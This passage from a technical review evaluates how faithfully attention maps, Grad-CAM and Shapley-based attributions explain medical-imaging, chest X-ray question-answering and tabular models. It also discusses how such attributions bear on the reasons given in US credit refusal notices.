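| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM barely beat the random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.176. Grad-CAM's own score hardly changed between the four columns, but the random order's score did. Black patches made the classifier lose confidence wherever they were placed, so even a good ranking could not score much better than a random one.

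The darkness of the patches was probably not the cause. The black patches were ten standard deviations below the average intensity, darker than anything in the test scans. Patches at the scan's own lowest intensity also look black to a person, but with them Grad-CAM's lead was 0.153, almost as large as with masking. A researcher who had used only the extreme value might have concluded that none of the maps contained any information about this classifier.

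Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout did best in all four columns, which is fairly good evidence that their maps identify influential patches. But their order depended on the test. They tied on deletion with attention masking, Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), and gradient attention rollout was ahead when only the first 30 per cent of removals were counted.

HiResCAM's weaker result is not surprising, because its exactness depends on the layers above the chosen one being linear, and this classifier combines the slices with another transformer, which is nonlinear.

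The maps' appearance was a poor guide to these results. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues display, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse. A radiologist choosing by eye would probably have preferred a method that performed worse.

### How much of the lead comes from knowing the class

The deletion test tracks confidence in a single class, so it favours Grad-CAM over class-agnostic methods such as raw attention. To compare the methods on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes.

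| Deletion score with attention masking | Map for one class | Same map for all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.512 |

After averaging, Grad-CAM did worse than the raw attention weights and only slightly better than a random order. Gradient attention rollout also no longer outperformed attention. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from information about the class rather than from better tracing of the computation.

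The averaged versions also use the absolute values of the gradients, while the originals set negative values to zero. A patch that counts strongly against a malignant diagnosis therefore ranks near the top of the averaged map, although removing it raises the confidence in that diagnosis. The averaging and the use of absolute values may each account for part of the worsening in Grad-CAM's result from 0.336 to 0.475.

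The raw attention weights did better than random in this comparison, at 0.407 against 0.512, so they carried some information about which patches mattered. But they don't depend on the class, so they can't show a doctor why the classifier chose "malignant" over "benign".

The classifier labelled only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly, although it was better at separating malignant cases from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.81. A map can be faithful to a weak classifier, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the methods' scores, but it makes it less certain that the same methods would come first for a classifier good enough to use in a hospital.

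### Other tests on medical transformers

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on four transformers. They used two datasets, one of 17,092 blood cell photographs and one of 780 breast ultrasound images. They conclude that Grad-CAM consistently performs better on all four networks, but their deletion scores, where lower is better, contradict this.

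| Images and method | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Blood cells, gradient attention rollout | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Ultrasound, gradient attention rollout | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Gradient attention rollout did better on ViT and Swin for both kinds of image. Grad-CAM did better on insertion in six of the eight comparisons, tied in one, and did worse on Swin for blood cells. The choice between the two methods seems to depend on the network. Poolpol and colleagues say their ranking is consistent with this study, but a comparison of only two methods can't show that both are better than the rest.

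Barekatain and Glocker also conclude that DINO, a transformer first trained on images without labels, is the easiest of the four to explain, and that hospitals should weigh this against accuracy. DINO classified 80.8 per cent of the ultrasound images correctly, compared with 89.7 per cent for Swin. But a deletion score depends on the network as well as the map. If DINO's confidence falls quickly whichever patches are missing, its score will be low for any ranking, and it is impossible to tell whether this happened without testing a random order for each network. Giving up nine points of accuracy for a better deletion score would be hard to justify on this evidence.

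Barekatain and Glocker also use the maps to explain errors. DINO classified one benign lesion as malignant with 79 per cent confidence, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the centre of the lesion. They infer that the network had focused on features associated with malignancy, such as irregular margins. But the map shows at most where the evidence was, not whether it was an irregular margin, the lesion's brightness, its texture or a measuring mark left in the image.

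Papers that report "Grad-CAM" results on different transformers may not be using the same method. Grad-CAM's formula needs feature maps arranged in a grid, but a transformer has tokens instead, so a developer has to choose a layer, decide which gradients to use, and arrange the tokens back into an image. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, identified 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, and found that most don't fully describe how they adapted it. Readers often can't reproduce the heatmaps or tell which calculation a good result supports.

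On chest radiographs, attention has usually done worse than methods that include gradients or relevance. *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (Komorowski et al., 2023) reports that relevance propagation for transformers outperformed LIME and attention maps on faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity.

Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used a sparse autoencoder to try to improve the method that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a patch's internal representation as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to something recognisable, such as fur or printed text. For each patch, Šula multiplied the strength of every pattern by the gradient of the class score with respect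 to that pattern, then used the results to set how much to raise or lower the patch's attention weights before combining the layers.

Šula tested the maps by replacing random groups of 20 patches with the image's average value and measuring the faithfulness correlation. On chest radiographs, the new method raised this correlation from 0.309 to 0.442. A control that scrambled the learned patterns reached only 0.319, so the extra processing alone did not explain the improvement. Two other faithfulness measures also improved. On endoscopy images, the correlation rose from 0.479 to 0.525.

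A correlation of 0.442 means the scores account for about 20 per cent of the variation in the effects of removing patches, up from about 10 per cent. Šula also chose the method's settings using the same three measures as in the final test, although on different images.

In ordinary photographs, the method often lowered the scores of patches that contained a watermark or copyright label. Šula suggests that this was "probably preventing the model from exploiting metadata text". This is mistaken, because the method changes only the map and the classifier still receives the text. If a radiograph classifier relied on a hospital's tag, removing the tag from the heatmap would hide the shortcut from the people who needed to see it.

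### Models that answer questions about chest X-rays

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and generates an answer. Developers also display attention heatmaps for these models, usually by colouring each image patch according to the attention it receives from the last word of the question. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested whether these heatmaps mark the patches that affect the answer.

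In one study, researchers asked models whether particular findings were present in chest radiographs. They covered each image one patch at a time with a uniform grey (256 patches for most models) and recorded how much this weakened the model's preference for its answer. They correlated these effects with the attention on each patch. On PadChest, a public dataset, the rank correlation was −0.098 for MedGemma, a medical model from Google. It was −0.050 and −0.168 for two versions of MedGemma trained further to answer consistently across rephrasings of a question, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model.

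LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it hardly used the radiographs. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time, so there was almost no effect for attention to correlate with.

Sadanandan and Behzadan describe attention as anticorrelated with causal importance, but correlations this small mean that the two rankings are nearly unrelated. The sign also varies, since the three versions of MedGemma had positive correlations on VinDr-CXR (0.061, 0.061 and 0.053). The negative relationship was clearer on PadChest when the comparison ignored whether covering a patch strengthened or weakened the answer. The MedGemma correlations were then between −0.20 and −0.26 for attention and between −0.21 and −0.28 for integrated gradients.

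Covering one small patch at a time is a form of leave-one-out, so it can miss redundant evidence, such as an enlarged heart that spans many patches. A faithful map could then correlate poorly with the measured effects. A researcher could check how much this matters by running the same test on a model whose heatmaps are known to be better.

The study includes two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, explained with Grad-CAM, as positive controls. According to a figure caption, they pass all three parts of the audit, but the paper reports no correlation with occlusion effects for either. The text reports success only on the comparison with radiologists' outlines and, for one classifier, on the insertion test. The finding that attention doesn't follow occlusion effects therefore has no positive control.

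The classifiers' advantage on the other two tests is smaller than the paper suggests. Both classifiers' maps agreed with the outlines published by Saporta and colleagues significantly better than shuffled maps did, on every measure. But one classifier's Grad-CAM maps placed 20.9 per cent of their total score inside the outlines, while attention in the most heavily retrained MedGemma placed 21.4 per cent there. On insertion, the classifier scored 0.690 with its own ranking and 0.666 with a random one. That difference of 0.024 was statistically significant, but it is no larger than the upper limit of the effects that Sadanandan and Behzadan report for the vision-language models and call uniformly small.

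The evidence against attention heatmaps is still considerable. On PadChest, MedGemma's attention overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes than with boxes the experimenters placed elsewhere. Yet hiding patches inside the radiologists' boxes accounted for 14.8 per cent of the total effect on the answer, although those patches received only 8.7 per cent of the attention. MedGemma seems to use the diseased area more than its heatmap indicates.

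Researchers can also test whether a model uses the diseased area by covering that area, which doesn't require a heatmap. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested CheXagent, a model that specialises in chest radiographs. They covered the radiologists' box around the diseased area in some images and a random area of the same size in others. On the VinDr-CXR dataset, covering the box weakened the model's answer much more than covering a random area. On PadChest, the difference was close to zero and could have been chance.

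*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) turns a test of this kind into a way of building a benchmark. For each model, the procedure has three steps:

1. Keep only the questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Use an image generator to remove the finding inside the radiologists' box, and keep the question if the answer changes.
3. Edit the area outside the box instead, and keep the question only if the answer stays the same.

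In the remaining cases, the researchers have evidence that the model used the outlined area, so a map that misses it is probably wrong. This largely solves the problem that made the earlier localisation scores hard to interpret. However, the benchmark leaves out every case in which the model relied on a shortcut elsewhere in the image, and those are the cases in which a hospital most needs an accurate map. The edits must also leave no traces of the generator inside the box, because such traces may themselves change the model's answer.

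### What heatmaps do for clinicians

Developers of medical classifiers often ask clinicians whether the heatmaps look right. For *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of lung diseases, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps of correctly classified radiographs. They judged that 95 per cent at least partly matched the expected abnormality, and rated the maps' plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. They noticed attention to artefacts in 9 per cent. Such ratings measure only plausibility, and the sample excluded misclassified radiographs, for which a clinician would most need a warning. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, although the method has failed other tests.

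Whether heatmaps improve diagnosis is a separate question from whether they show which features a classifier relies on. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they took about 25 per cent less time.

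This design can't show that the heatmaps caused the improvement. The radiologists always read the images without heatmaps first, so the second reading also benefited from practice. A heatmap that highlights a suspected tumour also reveals the network's prediction, and the study had no condition in which radiologists received that prediction without a heatmap. Sayres and colleagues included such a condition in their 2019 study of diabetic eye disease. According to Arun and colleagues, clinicians performed no better with saliency maps and the model's prediction than with the prediction alone.

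Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. In their study, 457 American hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest radiographs and judged the likely causes. The clinicians saw predictions from an accurate model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions with or without heatmaps.

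| Help from the model | Change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Accurate model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 |

Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, a much larger change than the improvement from the accurate model. Adding heatmaps to the biased model recovered an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from heatmaps, but even the top of that range is well below the 11.3 points lost.

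This result is close to what Adebayo and colleagues found when they showed people SmoothGrad maps from a dog classifier that relied on spurious features. In both studies, people had to notice that the highlighted area was wrong and also decide to distrust the prediction because of it. A more faithful map would help only with the first step.

In 2024, Kayser and colleagues gave 85 healthcare practitioners AI advice about chest radiographs, with a written explanation, a saliency map, or both. Written explanations made the practitioners rely too much on the advice, and adding saliency maps reduced this effect. The usefulness of an explanation also depended on whether it was correct and whether its correctness matched that of the advice. An accurate-looking explanation of wrong advice could therefore mislead practitioners. The VinDr-CXR audit included similar cases, in which the map marked a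 real abnormality but the classifier predicted the wrong disease.

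## Tabular classifiers

A table's columns have names such as "income" or "blood pressure", so readers can tell which feature a score refers to. However, researchers often average a tabular model's attention weights over many rows. The average describes the classifier's behaviour on a whole dataset rather than the single prediction that a patient or a refused borrower wants explained.

### Masks and attention over columns

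The network in *TabNet* (2019) processes a row in several steps and selects columns separately at each step. At step i it computes

M[i]·f,

where f contains the row's features and M[i] is a mask with one weight for each column. *TabSec* (2024), which uses the same design to detect insider threats, explains that a penalty during training favours masks that select few columns.

A weight of zero is more informative here than in a text classifier's attention layer, because the mask multiplies the columns before the network mixes them. If "age" has a weight of zero at step 2, the masked input to that step contains no age value. But the network computes the first mask from all the columns, and each later mask from the output of the previous step. Age can therefore affect the prediction by changing the weights on other columns, even if its own weight is always zero. A large weight is no more conclusive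 here than in a text classifier, since later layers may ignore the column.

"TabNet: Attentive Interpretable Tabular Learning" tests the model's masks on artificial tables. In one, the label depended only on columns 3 to 6, and the combined masks were almost zero everywhere else. Another table was a harder test because the relevant columns differed from row to row. The value in column 11 determined whether the label depended on columns 1 and 2 or on columns 3 to 6. The masks gave weight to column 11 and almost none to the other columns outside those two groups.

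The evidence from real data is weaker. *TabNet* reports that its model gave odour 43 per cent of the total importance on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, while LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLift gave it less than 30 per cent. The paper presents this as a strength of the model because odour alone is enough to classify more than 98.5 per cent of the mushrooms correctly, but that doesn't show how much this network relied on odour. The lower figures also come from a separate study, so they may describe a different network.

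*InterpreTabNet* (2024) finds TabNet's original masks hard to interpret because each one highlights several columns for the same row. It adds a setting that makes the masks sparser. At low values, the network was accurate, but its masks selected much the same columns at every step. Raising the setting gives clearer masks, but it requires training a new network, and the new masks don't explain the old one.

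FT-Transformer, from *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021), turns every column into a token and adds a summary token, from which it computes the prediction. A column's score is the average attention it receives from the summary token across all rows, heads and layers. The paper compared the resulting ranking with permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a column increases the error. The attention ranking matched permutation importance about as closely as integrated gradients did, and took much less computation. Attention scores need one pass through the network, while permutation importance needs one per column plus one for the intact table.

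The paper warns that attention and integrated gradients may each correlate with permutation importance without agreeing with each other. Suppose permutation importance ranks four columns as A, B, C, D, while one method ranks them as B, A, C, D and the other as A, B, D, C. Each method has a Kendall's τ of 0.67 with permutation importance, but their τ with each other is only 0.33. According to *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025), the comparison also covered only a few real datasets.

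### What the average leaves out

TabPFN and its relatives are tabular foundation models, trained once on a very large number of artificial tables. To classify rows of a new table, a user gives the model the table's labelled and unlabelled rows together, and the model predicts the missing labels without changing its parameters. Each cell is a token, and each row also has a label token, which holds either the known class or a placeholder. Every block applies attention between the columns of a row, then between the rows of a column, and then processes each token separately. The model computes the class scores from the label tokens that the last block outputs.

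Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN-Wide*, extended TabPFN to tables with tens of thousands of columns and scored each column by the attention it received from the label tokens. López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, use nearly the same score in a model for tables of molecular measurements:

sⱼ = (1/(L·H·M))·Σₗ Σₕ Σᵣ aᵣⱼ⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾,

where aᵣⱼ⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ is the attention weight from the label token of row r to column j in head h of block l. The sums run over L blocks, H heads and the M rows to be classified. TabOmics has 12 blocks with six heads each, so for 200 rows the score of a column is the average of 14,400 weights. Kolberg and colleagues also include the labelled rows, but in López-García and colleagues' tests on artificial tables this changed the results by at most 0.002.

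Attention weights averaged across all rows can put the features in the wrong order for an individual row. For example, if a lender classifies 100 applicants and the weights fall into two patterns that rank the features differently, the average ranking will be wrong for the applicants in at least one pattern.

| | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 applicants | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
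| 10 applicants | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

When the weights are averaged across the lender's applicants, missed payments rank last, but they rank first for ten of those applicants. The lender could keep each applicant's weights separate, and in TabOmics the weights for one unlabelled row don't depend on the other unlabelled rows. But the published tests evaluate the averages. López-García and colleagues say their results don't show that the scores faithfully explain individual predictions.

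Averaging attention weights over heads gives a head that the model could lose without harm as much weight as one it needs. JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, trained a transformer with 48 heads on each of 40 tables. They scored each head by multiplying its output by the gradient of the loss, and then compared six strategies for choosing which 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads to remove. In 116 of the 160 comparisons, the best result came from one of the two strategies that removed the lowest-scoring heads first, whereas chance would give about 53. The important heads were scattered over the layers and differed from table to table.

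Attention also differs between layers, so an average over all layers mixes different patterns. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN a table with two informative columns and six random ones. In the third layer, attention went mainly to the label token. It then spread over the columns, and by the twelfth and last layer it had concentrated on the two informative ones.

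The column score also omits the attention between rows, through which the model learns from the labelled examples, and the separate processing of each token. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shows that TabPFN depends on both. Spreading one layer's attention evenly over the labelled rows lowered the model's average classification score from 0.874 to 0.488, and switching off the per-token processing in a single block lowered it to 0.415. Some of the drop may come from the unusual values that later layers then receive, but a column score based on one of the three steps is still an incomplete account of the prediction.

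### Planted columns in very wide tables

Kolberg and colleagues tested their scores on artificial tables with 50 rows and between 200 and 5,000 columns, of which only three, five or seven carried information about the label. They counted how many of the k informative columns were among the k highest-scoring columns. By this measure, attention did about as well as a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees and scores each column by how much it improves their splits.

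López-García and colleagues extended the test to 30,000 columns and measured the probability that an informative column outranks a noise column. The probability stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 for TabOmics at every width, and TabPFN-Wide did not differ significantly. For the random forest, it fell from 0.73 at the narrowest width to 0.53 at the widest.

The two studies may disagree about random forests because they measure different things. A forest needs few splits to fit 50 rows, so it never uses most columns in a table of 30,000 and gives them a score of zero. Some informative columns are probably among them. López-García and colleagues count each tie as half a success, which pulls the result towards 0.5. Kolberg and colleagues look only at the top few columns, where ties at zero matter much less.

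In a table of 30,000 columns, even a probability of 0.83 to 0.86 means that between 4,200 and 5,200 noise columns outrank an informative one on average. Some informative columns may rank near the top and others in the middle, so this average doesn't show how many of the top ten are informative, which a biologist who can study only ten genes needs to know.

At 30,000 columns, TabPFN-Wide's attention still separated informative columns from noise about as well as TabOmics did, but its predictions had an AUROC of 0.484, no better than guessing. Attention can therefore mark informative columns even when the model fails to turn them into correct predictions, so a sensible attention ranking does not show that the predictions are reliable.

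One possible cause is that a column can keep its rank while its share of the attention shrinks. Suppose each of five informative columns has a query-key score 3 higher than every noise column's, so that softmax gives it about 20 times the weight. The five rank above all the noise columns in a table of any size, but together they get 34 per cent of the attention in a table of 200 columns and only 0.3 per cent in a table of 30,000. In the larger table, noise makes up nearly all of the weighted average.

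This can't be the whole explanation. TabOmics also uses softmax, and its training tables had at most 3,350 columns, compared with 5,000 for TabPFN-Wide. Yet its predictions had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65 on the widest tables. The rest of the network must also affect how much of a weak signal survives.

An AUROC near 0.5 also doesn't prove that the model ignores the informative columns, since it may use them incorrectly. An experimenter could check by shuffling their values among the unlabelled rows and seeing whether the predictions change. The planted-column test can't show whether the model uses these columns, because it compares the scores only with the source of the labels, not with the model's output.

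Hu and Ghelichi come closer to testing what the model uses, because they also computed SHAP values, which depend on its predictions. The two informative columns always received the most attention, even when they added random columns until the table had 512 or mislabelled up to 35 per cent of the rows. When they instead added columns derived from the informative ones, these sometimes displaced an original from the top two, while the AUROC remained high.

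A test that accepts only the two original columns would count high attention on a derived column as an error. But when the table had eight derived columns, one of the originals also fell out of the top two by SHAP value. The model had probably used a copy, in which case the high attention on that copy was correct. This is modest evidence for the attention scores, and it comes from artificial tables with only two informative columns.

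### Gene rankings in cancer data

Real data comes without a list of informative columns, so López-García and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked genes were useful to another classifier. On eight datasets of gene activity in tumours, they trained a logistic regression on the highest-ranked genes and tested it on patients whom the ranking method had not seen. They also compared the top 100 genes from different folds, which are different splits of the same patients into training and test sets. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of genes they share divided by the number that appear in either.

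| Ranking method | AUROC, top 10 genes | AUROC, top 50 genes | Overlap between folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics attention | 0.926 | 0.955 | 0.34 |
| TabPFN-Wide attention | 0.929 | 0.956 | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 0.920 | 0.949 | 0.14 |
| ANOVA | 0.897 | 0.927 | 0.61 |
| Random choice | 0.782 | 0.884 | – |

With the top 50 genes from TabOmics, the logistic regression did as well as with all the genes (0.953). But the rankings were unstable. Two lists of 100 genes had about 51 in common (an overlap of 0.34), even though their training sets shared three-quarters of their patients. ANOVA, a simple test of whether each gene on its own differs between the classes, produced lists with about 76 genes in common.

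ANOVA ranked the genes more consistently than attention did, but the genes it chose predicted worse. This is probably because ANOVA ignores overlap between genes, so its list can include many that carry the same information. Attention rankings may include fewer such duplicates, but then small changes in the data can determine which gene from a correlated group appears. Researchers should therefore be cautious about drawing conclusions from the absence of a particular gene.

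Comparisons with known biology are harder to interpret. In two breast cancer datasets, the ten genes with the most attention in TabOmics included an average of 4.8 and 4.2 genes from PAM50, a set of 50 genes that doctors use to classify breast tumours. The average expected by chance was 0.03 or less. But the labels in these datasets are the PAM50 subtypes, so the result shows that attention was high on genes that define the labels. López-García and colleagues don't claim it as a biological discovery.

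Kolberg and colleagues searched the medical literature for their top ten genes in each of four cancers. They found direct links for nine of the breast cancer genes and six of the ovarian cancer genes, but for only three in sarcoma and one in glioma. They did not repeat the search for ten randomly chosen genes, so it is unclear how many links to expect by chance. Such a search can also turn up false links. The paper cited for MT1F, one of the six ovarian cancer genes, is about a different gene, MTA1.

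### Adding noise to one row's columns

OpenXAI, a benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests explanations of individual predictions. Shanklin and colleagues include two of its measures among the eight they compare. Both add random noise to some of the columns in a row and record the size of the change in the prediction:

PGI = E|f(x) − f(x with noise in the top k features)|,

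PGU = E|f(x) − f(x with noise in all the other features)|.

A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. The benchmark averages the results over several values of k.

These measures don't require choosing a value to stand for "absent", but their results depend on the type of noise. For a linear model, adding noise of the same size to every feature favours ranking features by slope over ranking them by contribution, as lowering every feature by 0.1 did in the deletion test.

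Table columns have different units, so the experimenter has to decide how much noise in income is equivalent to one missed payment. Noise can also create impossible rows, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history.

These tests could help show whether a local explanation adds anything to a global one. An experimenter could measure PGI for a TabPFN-type model twice, first using its average ranking for every row and then using a separate ranking for each row. If the separate rankings scored no better, they would add no information about which columns affect individual predictions.

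### Principal reasons for a credit refusal

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the official interpretation forbids lenders to omit any factor that was a principal reason. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply, and a 2026 change to the regulation kept the requirement to notify applicants.

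A global ranking can't supply these reasons. In the earlier attention example, it would put income first for every refused applicant, including the ten for whom missed payments got the most attention. It would list income even for someone whose high salary counted in their favour, because average attention doesn't show whether a feature helped or hurt an application. An applicant who received such a notice might try to earn more when the problem was an unpaid bill, or never check whether the lender's record of missed payments was correct.

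*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates Shapley values from a table and a model's predictions, without running the model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich point out that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, so their estimates aim to be "true to the data" rather than "true to the model". An outside auditor might find these estimates useful, but a lender has its own model and must report the factors that model scored.

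Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues developed at the bank Wells Fargo. It has three steps:

1. Group related columns into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved reference profile, and use Shapley values to divide the difference between its score and the applicant's among the factors.
3. Name the factors with the largest shares.

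With ten factors, the Shapley calculation requires a score for each of the 1,024 combinations of the applicant's values and the reference values. A lender could enter all of them as unlabelled rows in TabOmics or a similar model, which could score them in a single pass because unlabelled rows don't influence one another. The lender would not need attention weights.

A feature's attribution depends on the reference applicant used for comparison. Suppose the log-odds of default rise by 0.05 for every $1,000 less in income and by 0.03 for every percentage point of utilisation, the share of available credit that a borrower is using. An applicant earns $40,000 and has a utilisation of 80 per cent. Compared with someone who barely qualified, with $50,000 and 40 per cent, income adds 0.5 to the log-odds and utilisation adds 1.2. Compared with a strong applicant, with $100,000 and 30 per cent, income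 adds 3.0 and utilisation adds 1.5, so income replaces utilisation as the leading reason.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved and where the application fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their illustration uses a strong profile, at the 75th percentile of every column. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable comparisons, one with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, which supports Shanklin and colleagues' argument, and one with all applicants. A reference near the threshold fits the purpose of the notice better, but the law doesn't seem to require it.

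*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages the Shapley values over several applicants who passed, to avoid depending on a single profile. It replaces whole groups of columns at once, so the columns within a group always come from the same person. But it doesn't check whether the combinations of groups are plausible.

How to treat interactions between features is harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (falling behind on payments) adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

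| Factor | Shapley share | Reduction if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the utilisation figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

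Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is a form of leave-one-out, so it misses redundant factors. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, neither appears on the notice, whereas Shapley values would split the penalty equally between them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't specify which of the two approaches to use. A lender who uses Shapley values still has to justify using them to choose the reasons an applicant sees.

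Grouping columns can also change the reasons. If the lender treats credit history and utilisation as one factor, that factor's share is 4 and it ranks first. It also matters whether the lender groups the columns before or after calculating Shapley values, because *Conditional Weight of Evidence* notes that a group's Shapley value is not generally the sum of its columns' values. Suppose three columns add 6 to the log-odds only when all three are bad, and the first two belong to the same group. Calculated separately, each column gets 2, so the group's total is 4. If the lender forms the group first, the group and the third column get 3 each. If a delinquency adds 3.5, the group ranks above it in the first calculation and below it in the second. A lender can therefore change the reasons on a notice without changing the model or its decisions, so anyone checking the notice needs to know the groups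 and the reference used.
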